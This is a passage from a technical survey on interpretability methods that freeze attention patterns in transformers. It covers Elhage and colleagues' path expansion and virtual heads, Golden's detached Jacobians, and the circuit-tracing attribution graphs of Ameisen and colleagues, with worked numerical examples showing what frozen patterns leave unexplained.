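A·ΔV is the effect through the value path, with the old pattern applied to the change in values. ΔA·V is the effect through the pattern path, with the change in the pattern applied to the old values. The last term, ΔA·ΔV, is an interaction that appears only when both change. Making a small change ten times smaller makes the first two terms about ten times smaller and the interaction about a hundred times smaller. For a very small change, the interaction is therefore negligible, which leaves dA·V + A·dV.

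The pattern path has two branches, which *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) calls the query path and the key path. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, derive all three effects of a small change dx_m at position m on the head's output at position i. In the notation used here, they are

```
value path:  A_im · dx_m · W_OV
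key path:    A_im · ds_im · (x_m − μ_i) · W_OV
query path:  dx_i · W_QK · C_i · W_OV / √d_head     (only if m = i)
```

Here ds_im is the change in the score that comes from the key, μ_i is the attention-weighted mean of the vectors the head reads, and C_i is their attention-weighted covariance. The key path is weak if token m's vector is close to μ_i. The query path depends on how much the attended vectors differ from one another. If they differ along only one direction, changing the query can move the output along at most one direction, and if they are identical, it cannot move the output at all.

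The pattern path can change whether a difference between two inputs shrinks or grows. Do and Thai searched four models, from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, for directions in which a small difference shrinks when the attention weights stay fixed but grows when they can respond, and found such directions in all four. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, every direction in a 47-dimensional subspace behaved this way. The comparison across models used only two prompts per model and a sample of directions, so it does not establish how common the reversal is.

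*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how keys and values in Qwen3-4B-Base change when the question accompanying a text is relevant rather than irrelevant. The two shifts were only weakly correlated across heads (r = 0.342). Keys shifted most in the middle layers and values in the late layers, so a head's values can respond strongly even when its keys do not.

### Who gets the interaction

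For larger changes, the interaction can be as large as the other terms. Doubling the whole input in the running example raised the output from 0.575 to 1.963. The value path accounts for 0.575 of this 1.388 rise, the pattern path for 0.406 and the interaction for another 0.406, up to rounding.

Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, apply the same split to models that process images and text, comparing a head's output with and without worked examples in the prompt. The examples add a fourth term for what the head reads directly from them. Part of the pattern term is a loss of attention to the original tokens, since some attention now goes to the examples. Their method for reproducing the effect of the examples without including them adjusts the pattern and the values together, because the examples change both.

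In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report only a pattern term and a value term. They include the interaction in the value term by applying the new pattern to the change in values. They added a concept vector to the hidden state at one of ten positions and asked the model which position it was. Removing the value term lowered accuracy more than removing the pattern term in all three models they tested, but this result does not isolate the value path because the value term includes the interaction.

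Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) choose the opposite grouping. They define the part of an effect that runs through attention weights as whatever disappears when they freeze every later attention pattern. For a single head, this assigns the interaction to the pattern path. In the doubling example, Zou and colleagues' grouping gives 0.981 for values and 0.406 for the pattern, while Tanyel and Ayvaz's gives 0.575 and 0.812, so which path looks more important depends only on the grouping.

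Changing each part separately does not avoid the problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments that replaced either a head's pattern or its OV circuit's output. For one prompt arrangement, the two replacements scored 0.35 and 0.88 on the paper's recovery measure, and the paper warns against treating such results as adding up to the full effect.

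## Freezing the pattern and the linear map that results

Freezing one head's pattern leaves only the value path, which is linear. In a model with only attention layers, freezing every pattern makes the whole computation from tokens to predictions one linear map.

### Running the model twice

Elhage and colleagues described freezing attention patterns as a thought experiment. They had split each head into a QK circuit and an OV circuit and asked whether it was legitimate to study the two separately. In the thought experiment, one runs the model on a text and stores every attention pattern, then runs it again on the same text, replacing each pattern with the stored one. The output doesn't change, because the stored patterns are the ones the model would have computed anyway. But queries and keys have no effect in the second run, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

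With one attention layer, the function is short enough to write out. Let T be a matrix with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry, with a 1 in the column of the token at that position and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix W_E turns T into the initial residual stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into logits. Leaving out normalisation, biases and position embeddings, this gives

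```
logits = T·W_E·W_U + Σ_h A^h · T · (W_E·W_OV^h·W_U)
```

The first term is the effect of each token on the prediction at its own position. In the second term, the product in brackets is a fixed table for each head, with a row for every token the head might read and a column for every token the model might predict. Once A^h is frozen, a token's contribution is its attention weight times its row of the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model this way to seeing all the weights of a giant linear regression. The procedure is clear, but the table is too large for anyone to keep in mind all at once.

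### Paths through several layers

For deeper models, Elhage and colleagues use the symbol ⊗ to combine an operation on positions with an operation on vectors. With one row per position, as here, A ⊗ W stands for the map that turns X into A·X·W. Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, so one attention layer is the map

```
Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h
```

where Id leaves X unchanged. Applying a second layer to the result of the first and multiplying out gives

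```
Id + Σ_h1 A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1
   + Σ_h2 A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2
   + Σ_h1,h2 (A^h2·A^h1) ⊗ (W_OV^h1·W_OV^h2)
```

Each term is a path from the embeddings to the output. In the last line, a first-layer head h1 moves information to some position, and a second-layer head h2 moves it on from there. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, each the product of the two heads' corresponding matrices.

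Suppose that h1 mostly attends to the previous token. From position 2 it gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to positions 1 and 2, and from position 3 it gives 0.9 and 0.1 to positions 2 and 3. From position 3, h2 gives 0.8 to position 2 and 0.2 to position 3. The virtual head's weights from position 3 are then

```
position 1:  0.8 × 0.9             = 0.72
position 2:  0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
position 3:  0.2 × 0.1             = 0.02
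```

When two attention heads compose, the product of their frozen patterns is the pattern of a virtual head, and each of its rows still sums to one. If both heads attend mostly to the previous token, the virtual head attends mostly to the token two back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already serve that purpose.

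The number of paths grows quickly with depth. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 paths: the direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer. Twelve such layers give 13¹², or about 23 trillion.

### Measuring what chains of heads contribute

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model they were studying. Setting a head's output to zero would not answer this, because it removes the head from every path at once. The contribution of a pair exists only in the expanded equation, so there is no single activation to delete. They found a way to limit the length of the paths instead:

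1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns forced. Save each head's new output, but add the one saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 to allow paths through one more head each time.

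The calculation is easy to follow for a text with a single token, because every attention weight is then 1. In this example, the embedding is the number 1, and each layer has one head, which multiplies its input by 0.5 in the first layer and by 0.4 in the second.

| Run | Added by the two heads | Final residual stream | Outputs saved for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
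| 3 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |

Run 2 includes only the direct path, and run 3 adds the paths through a single head. In run 3 the second head receives 1.5 instead of 1, so its saved output rises to 0.6, of which 0.2 has passed through both heads. Run 4 includes that 0.2 and matches the ordinary model's output, 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. In a real model, the drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the newly added paths improve the predictions.

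Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads in their two-layer model had only a small marginal effect on the loss. They concluded that the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, deserved more attention.

Forcing the patterns restricts the measurement to the value path. In run 2 no head adds anything to the residual stream, so if the second-layer heads recomputed their patterns, they would form queries and keys from the embeddings alone and might attend to different tokens. The change in loss would then reflect both the missing values and the altered attention.

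The restriction matters a great deal for induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in the same models. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. If a text contains "red fox" and later "red", the head attends to "fox" and predicts it as the next token. It can find "fox" because a first-layer head has copied information about "red" into the residual stream at "fox", where it becomes part of the key. But the algorithm makes the induction head attend to "fox" even in runs where the first-layer head's output never reaches it, and so attributes the prediction to a single head.

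A small effect of virtual heads therefore does not show how much heads depend on one another to determine where they attend. Elhage and colleagues make this point and note that variants of the algorithm could isolate the effects on queries or keys. They later corrected a separate measure, based on the weights alone, that had missed some of this dependence. Two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

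### Freezing the rest of the model

In an ordinary language model, researchers must also freeze parts of layer normalisation and the MLP layers. For normalisation, they only need to record the denominator at each position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the recorded denominators rescale every path that passes through them, which makes it hard to compare paths through different layers.

The nonlinear functions in MLP layers can also be written as the input times a factor that depends on it. For ReLU, the factor is 0 or 1. Swish, a smoother function used in many recent models, multiplies an input h by σ(h), where σ is the sigmoid. At h = 2 this factor is 0.881, and holding it constant leaves a linear function with slope 0.881. GELU, which prevented Elhage and colleagues from extending their method to MLP layers, has the same form. Freezing these factors makes an MLP layer linear but leaves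 unexplained how strongly each neuron responds, just as freezing the attention pattern leaves unexplained where each head attends.

In practice, researchers rarely need to overwrite anything by hand. They can run the model once and apply a stop-gradient to each quantity they want to freeze. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the command is `detach()`:

```
# attention
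out = softmax(scores).detach() @ values

# layer normalisation
out = (x - mean(x)) / sqrt(var(x) + eps).detach()

# Swish
out = h * sigmoid(h).detach()
```

Freezing the attention pattern doesn't change the numbers the forward pass computes, but the gradients from the backward pass are now the coefficients of the resulting linear map.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proposed the first two of these changes to correct a common way of explaining predictions, which multiplies each input by its gradient and treats the product as that input's contribution. For a linear function with no constant term, the contributions sum to the output. In the running example, the head's output is 0.575, but the contributions sum to 1.424 if the queries, keys and values are all proportional to the input. The values account for 0.575 and the scores for the other 0.849. Detaching the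 pattern removes this excess, which Ali and colleagues show is twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights.

Layer normalisation produces the opposite error. Scaling up the input vector hardly changes the normalised output, so the contributions sum to almost nothing. If the variance of the entries is 1 and eps, the small constant that prevents division by zero, is 0.00001, the sum shrinks by a factor of about 100,000. Detaching the denominator restores the sum.

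### Whole language models as linear maps

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies all three kinds of stop-gradient to complete language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The method builds on work with image-denoising networks that use ReLU and have no bias terms, where the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input gives the exact output. Many open language models also have no biases in their linear layers, but their attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions break this property, and the stop-gradients restore it.

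Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian. It contains one square matrix for each token in the prompt, and the output is

```
y = Σ_i J_i · x_i
```

where x_i is the embedding of token i as a column and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 components, so each J_i has more than nine million entries. The matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt, since every token affects the frozen quantities.

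For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum reproduced the models' output with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. Golden's later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, brings the error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The error comes from rounding, not from an approximation in the method, because it shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gives a result far from the models' output.

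Golden then examined the matrices with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each with a strength. A few pairs carried nearly all the strength. The stable rank measures this concentration as the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest square, and it equals 1 if a single pair carries all the strength. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.06 for the first token in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. For the Marin prompt, the strongest input directions in Llama resembled tokens from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions resembled plausible next tokens, such as "most" and "first". Similar matrices for intermediate layers were unintelligible in early layers but showed recognisable words in later ones.

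Golden also used the matrices to steer models. In one trial, Golden applied the detached Jacobian from an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate" to the embeddings of a new prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued the new prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden sees such results as support for the idea that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic content. The evidence is thin because it covers only one prompt for each of three models. The effect may also be close to adding a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector, because a matrix dominated by one pair of directions produces nearly the same output direction for any input.

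Exact reconstruction is a limited test, because many matrices can map one input to the same output. In Llama 3, the MLP layers multiply two functions of the input, Swish(W·x) and Z·x, entry by entry. Golden freezes the first and lets the second vary. Freezing Z·x and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would give the same output, but would attribute it to the input directions in W's rows rather than those in Z's. A match therefore confirms that the code has frozen enough to make the model linear, but provides no evidence that this choice of what to freeze is the most informative one.

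### Exact at one prompt

The frozen map is exact only for the prompt that supplied the frozen quantities. A ReLU network without biases keeps the same linear map as the input changes, until some neuron switches on or off. In a transformer, the attention weights and normalization denominators vary continuously with the input, so almost any change to the input changes the map. Golden describes these models as "pointwise" linear for this reason and computes a new set of matrices for every prompt.

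The frozen map differs from a first-order Taylor expansion, which is what "linear approximation" usually means. A Taylor expansion starts from the known output and adds the ordinary Jacobian times the change in the input. That Jacobian accounts for how the attention weights change with the input. The frozen map reproduces the output at the original input, but gives the wrong slope whenever a change in the input affects the pattern.

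The running example shows the difference. Change the third token's value from −1 to 0, first with its score fixed at 0 and then with its score changed as well:

| Third value | Third score | True output | Frozen pattern | First-order Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.422 | 0.665 | 0.382 |
| 0 | −4 | 0.730 | 0.665 | 1.233 |

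If only the value changes, the frozen pattern gives the exact answer, however large the change. If the score also rises to 2, attention weight shifts from the first token to the third, and the true output falls to 0.422, but the frozen pattern gives 0.665, which is a rise. The Taylor expansion correctly predicts a fall and is within 0.04 of the true output. If the score instead drops to −4, the Taylor expansion overshoots badly and the frozen pattern is closer. A researcher who edits an activation and reruns the model with its patterns frozen gets the numbers in the fourth column.

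The ordinary Jacobian is the right tool for small perturbations. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) used it in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* to study how such perturbations travel through three models, and they class Golden's detached Jacobian among approximate linearisations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary Jacobian's effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the response, was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all layers combined, out of 4,096 dimensions. Golden likewise found that the detached Jacobian uses fewer dimensions at greater depth. The two results agree in outline, but the ordinary Jacobian describes how the model responds to perturbations, while the detached Jacobian describes how the embeddings make up a particular output.

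*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) compares gradients with and without frozen attention patterns. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a list of words the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. To build the lens, the researchers computed ordinary Jacobians from each layer to the end of the model and averaged them over a thousand prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they also tried blocking gradients through queries and keys, leaving only the value path through attention. Both versions were about equally good at revealing intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, though blocking the gradients sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect on the output. The pattern path may matter less here because its effects vary between prompts and partly cancel in the average, which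 would not happen in an explanation of a single prompt.

Golden distinguishes methods that find a model's internal variables, such as the Jacobian lens, from methods that show how the model computes them, such as the detached Jacobian. For attention, the detached Jacobian shows only part of the computation. It shows how the model combines what its heads read, but it holds the attention weights fixed at their recorded values, so it doesn't show how they depend on queries and keys.

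## Attribution graphs built on frozen patterns and what they miss

Golden's matrices connect each token's embedding directly to the output and skip the steps in between. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns to recover those steps. Their method, circuit tracing, produces an attribution graph for one prediction. The nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs, and each edge measures how much one node directly adds to another. Once the patterns are frozen, the edges are exact, but like Golden's matrices, they don't explain the attention weights.

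### From attention features to transcoders

In 2024 researchers had already used frozen patterns to trace features in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse dictionaries on the outputs of the attention layers and traced backward from one active feature. With the attention pattern frozen, that feature's input is a sum of contributions from the tokens that the heads read. The researchers could find the token that contributed most, identify the features behind that contribution, and repeat the procedure from an earlier layer. They could not trace through the MLP layers this way, because those layers stay nonlinear when only the patterns are frozen.

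A transcoder avoids this obstacle by replacing an MLP layer with a much wider one in which few units are active on any one token. Each unit is a feature with an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector with the residual stream is the feature's preactivation. If the preactivation exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation, and the feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by the activation, to the layer's output. Otherwise the feature adds nothing. Dunefsky and colleagues built graphs from transcoders in 2024, with a separate transcoder for each layer.

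Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and each later one. This shortens the graphs. In one example, a per-layer transcoder gives a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version collapses into features in the first layer. However, the new structure may differ from the original model's. In the same example, the per-layer graph shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other across layers, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

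The largest cross-layer transcoder trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and a reconstruction error of about 21.7%.

### The local replacement model

One could simply put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and run the model, letting the attention layers compute their patterns as usual. For the research model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate for explaining individual predictions, since small errors in one layer grow in the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt:

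1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the recorded MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, as a constant.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

On this prompt, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model. The construction guarantees this match, as it does in Golden's reconstruction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. The replacement model's only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold of each feature.

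### Edges and their sum

The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, errors (the constants from step 3) and output logits. Let a_s be the activation of a source feature s, and let t be a feature in a later layer, at the same position or a later one. The edge between them is

```
A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t,   where w_s→t = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ→t · e_tᵀ
```

Here d_s,ℓ is the decoder vector of s for layer ℓ, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and the sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. The matrix J_ℓ→t is the Jacobian of the original model from the residual stream at the source's position and layer ℓ to the residual stream that t reads. The researchers compute it with stop-gradients on attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs. The stop-gradients on MLP outputs keep the effects of intermediate features out of the edge. If s influences t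 through a third feature, the graph shows this as two consecutive edges.

The preactivation of t is then the sum of its incoming edges:

```
h_t = Σ_s A_s→t
```

Ameisen and colleagues print this sum with w in place of A, which leaves out the source activations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct form. If the layers have bias terms, the edges sum to the preactivation minus a constant. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), a study of image generators, gives this version in full.

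For example, suppose that feature t is active at position 3. One head connects the positions, and from position 3 it gives a weight of 0.8 to position 1 and 0.2 to position 2. The "match" column is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the encoder vector of t. If the path goes through the head, the decoder vector first passes through the head's OV circuit.

| Source | Position | Activation | Attention weight | Match | Edge |
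|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Feature B | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Feature C | 3 | 1 | none (residual stream) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature D | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | 3 | | | | 0.3 |
| Preactivation of t | | | | | 3.0 |

One backward pass gives all the edges into a target t. The researcher starts the gradient at the encoder vector of t, sends it back through the frozen model, and takes its dot product with each source's output. The number of backward passes needed for a whole graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

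Additivity also limits what a feature can compute in one step. Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5, so it is active for 1+4 and 2+3. If each number contributes separately to the preactivation, the preactivations for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. The feature must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to explain why Haiku has intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36+59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The argument assumes that heads attend to the two numbers the same way in all four sums. This is plausible for short arithmetic prompts with a fixed layout, which is one reason such prompts suit frozen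 patterns.

### Where the attention weights enter

As in Elhage and colleagues' expansion, the Jacobian in the edge formula is a sum over all paths from the source to the target:

```
J = Σ_p π_p
```

A path's contribution π_p is the product of one factor A^h_ij · W_OV^h for each head h that carries the path from a position j to a position i, rescaled by the frozen normalisation denominators.

An edge between features at the same position includes a path through the residual stream that involves no attention. Every path between different positions passes through at least one head, so it includes at least one attention weight. If the weight had been 0.1 instead of 0.8, Feature A's edge would have been 0.3 instead of 2.4. But the graph treats the 0.8 as a fixed multiplier and has no node that explains its value.

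The graph can miss a feature's effect on attention. Suppose that feature D makes the head attend to position 1 by adding 2 to that position's score. Without D, the weights would be 0.35 and 0.65, and the preactivation of t would fall from 3.0 to 1.2. D's edge to t is still zero, because the OV circuit maps D's decoder vector to a vector that has no effect on t's preactivation. D affects t only through the attention pattern, and the graph contains only value paths.

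### Making a graph readable

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If N is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another through paths of any length is the corresponding entry of

```
N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I
```

Researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They then inspect the features by hand and group similar ones.

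Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained error. The replacement score is the share of influence from the tokens to the output that flows entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes. On one test prompt, the cross-layer transcoder reached a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders.

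Neither score penalises a graph for leaving attention unexplained, so a graph could score a perfect 1 on both without explaining any attention weight. In the example above, the error node supplies 0.3 of the input to t and lowers the scores, but the absence of any edge for Feature D does not affect them.

### What the validation experiments test

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions about the original model need separate tests. Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts to compare the graphs' influence scores with the effects of interventions. They set each feature in a graph to zero, ran the original model from that point, and recorded the relative change in later features. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the feature pairs identically.

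Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model, and compared the changes layer by layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. They agreed much less in later layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the local replacement model does not recompute its normalisation denominators.

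The 0.8 measures errors from the transcoder and the frozen normalisation, but not errors from freezing attention. According to a footnote, the researchers froze the attention patterns in the original model as well, so perturbations could not change the patterns in either model. They also kept patterns fixed in their other perturbation experiments, so the same caution applies to the correlation of 0.72. In the worked example, deleting Feature D under frozen patterns would leave the preactivation of t at 3.0. This result would match the graph, which shows no effect from Feature D, although deleting it in the freely running model would lower the preactivation to 1.2.

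Frozen patterns also make the direct edges almost certain to pass an intervention test. If a researcher doubles Feature A's activation from 2 to 4, the graph predicts that the preactivation of t rises by 2.4. The intervention multiplies the same change by the same decoder, OV circuit, attention weight and encoder, so it produces nearly the same rise. Ameisen and colleagues point this out, and add that the edge is certain to pass if the intervention extends exactly to the layer where the target reads.

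The informative tests measure knock-on effects. If a graph has edges from one feature to a second and from the second to a third, suppressing the first must lower the second, but the third may not change. In the case studies, knock-on effects usually went in the expected direction. However, the tests were coarse because the researchers often changed whole groups of features, usually had to reverse the activations instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

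### Three prompts

Ameisen and colleagues give three examples where a graph omits something that attention probably contributes.

In the first example, a text introduces "Aunt Sally" and later stops after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. In effect, it shows that the model predicted the name because the name was in the text. An induction head would find "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", but the graph has no edge from either "Aunt" to the choice of "Sally". The researchers call this a kind of regression, since Elhage and colleagues had explained the behaviour in much smaller models.

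In the second example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model chooses B. The main path in the graph starts from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)". Other paths lead from the token "B" and through a feature that promotes saying "B". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. It could have looked much the same if the model had chosen B because it tends to pick the middle option.

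Here the researchers investigated further by hand and found three features that appear to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers proposed that heads use the features to find the right option, but they call much of this account conjecture. Another possibility is that the model tags "B" and "1945" with a shared label and uses it to attend directly to the letter. Kamath and colleagues later explained attention patterns of this kind in terms of query-side and key-side features.

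The third prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with the rest of the acronym, "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and from there to "DAG". But "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesise that the word mainly affects where heads attend. Their steering experiments held the attention patterns fixed, so they could not test this. The word may also have little to contribute because the prompt already supplies its initial.

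The omission of "National" is the hardest of the three to notice. The graphs for "Sally" and the multiple-choice question are so sparse that a reader can tell something is missing, while the acronym graph looks like a full explanation in which one word does not matter. A weak edge can mean that a token is irrelevant or that it acts through the attention patterns, and the graph alone does not show which.

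### The case for freezing and the case against

Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing because it separates the question of what the model does given its attention patterns from the question of why it has those patterns. With the patterns frozen, the first question has a definite answer because the contributions add up. The second is harder because an attention score depends on pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The researchers see no reason to wait for an answer to the second question before using answers to the first. They used their graphs for arithmetic, factual recall and acronyms to predict the effects of interventions, and many of these predictions held up.

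The objection is that the frozen graph sometimes explains only a small part of the computation. In the multiple-choice question, the model has to find the correct option, and once a head attends to it, little remains except to copy the letter. The frozen graph explains the copying but not why the head attended to that option. Ameisen and colleagues concede that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) start from the same objection in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, where they call understanding why each head attends where it does a crucial part of finding circuits.

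It is unclear how common such prompts are. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the crux, so we cannot estimate the frequency from their successes. They suspect that attention is the crux in a wide variety of prompts.

The graph also doesn't show when attention matters, though it does show when the transcoder fails. For a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was obvious that the graph could not explain the model's refusal. Frozen attention weights produce no comparable sign, because the error-corrected model reproduces the output exactly, whatever the reason for the weights.

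Freezing attention patterns also causes a problem when researchers look for connections that hold across prompts. The part of an edge that runs through the residual stream depends on the prompt only through the source's activation, so researchers can calculate its weight once for the whole model. The part that runs through heads also depends on attention weights, which change from prompt to prompt. To describe that part in general, researchers have to know when each head attends to which positions, and freezing the patterns leaves that unexplained.

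### Frozen patterns in later tools and studies

Although Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graphs in July 2025, many later studies continued to use the simpler version, probably partly for convenience. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds frozen-pattern graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Several groups have built on it, though Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues warn that the resulting circuits often miss features relevant to attention.

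Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, provide software that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes the results to that library. They list frozen attention as their first limitation and call attention attribution an important next step. Their graphs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B reach replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, so both scores can be high while attention remains unexplained. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the explanation leaves out attention routing.

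Developers of new transcoders still compete on replacement and completeness scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. The best improves the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 over a per-layer design with the same number of active features. These gains come from explaining the MLP layers better, and they do not help explain why the model attends to what it does.

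*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of how AI agents use stored information, also detaches the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. It describes the resulting direct effects as exact, which is true for the frozen model. If an agent's main difficulty is finding the right entry among many, these effects cover only what happens after attention has found it.

Yang and colleagues trace circuits in Gemma 3 4B, a model that reads both images and text. They freeze its attention patterns but do not discuss this in their limitations. In one example, the model describes a picture of a six-fingered hand as having five fingers. They suggest that features for an ordinary hand activate a "five" circuit and outweigh the features that count fingers. This may be right, but the language model may also have barely attended to the part of the image with the extra finger. A graph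 built on frozen patterns does not explain where the model attends, because it takes those patterns as given. The study's attention maps do not explain this either, because they come from the separate network that encodes the image.

Mazur and colleagues apply the method to FLUX.1, an image generator that processes the prompt and the image in two streams. In the part of the model they study, the streams exchange information only through attention, so every edge from a word to an image patch is scaled by frozen attention weights. Their intervention experiments are less restricted than those of Ameisen and colleagues. They change a feature's activation, use the transcoder to compute the MLP layer that contains it, and run the rest of the model normally, including attention. The attention patterns can therefore change in response to the intervention, and a successful intervention works despite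 any such changes.

For ten of these experiments, annotators compared pairs of images without knowing which came from the altered model. In one test, the researchers tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features selected from the graph did this more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The graphs were therefore useful for choosing interventions, even though they don't explain why the model attends where it does. The result does not show how much better the choice would have been if the graphs had included that information.

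Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, combine attribution graphs built on frozen attention patterns with separate tests of attention. They examine whether Qwen3 models plan ahead, for instance by choosing "an" over "a" because the next word will be "accountant". The features for "accountant" and those that promote "an" are active at the same position, so the link between them can run through the residual stream, and freezing the patterns is a minor concern for that link.

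Their second task, completing a rhyming couplet, depends much more on where the model attends. Given a first line ending in "stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model ends the second line with "laid". The graph contains the path that carries the sound "-ayed" from the first line to the second. Hanna and Ameisen propose that features active near the end of the second line make heads attend to the end of the first, where other features mark a line ending. This part of the mechanism involves queries and keys, so the graph has no edges for it.

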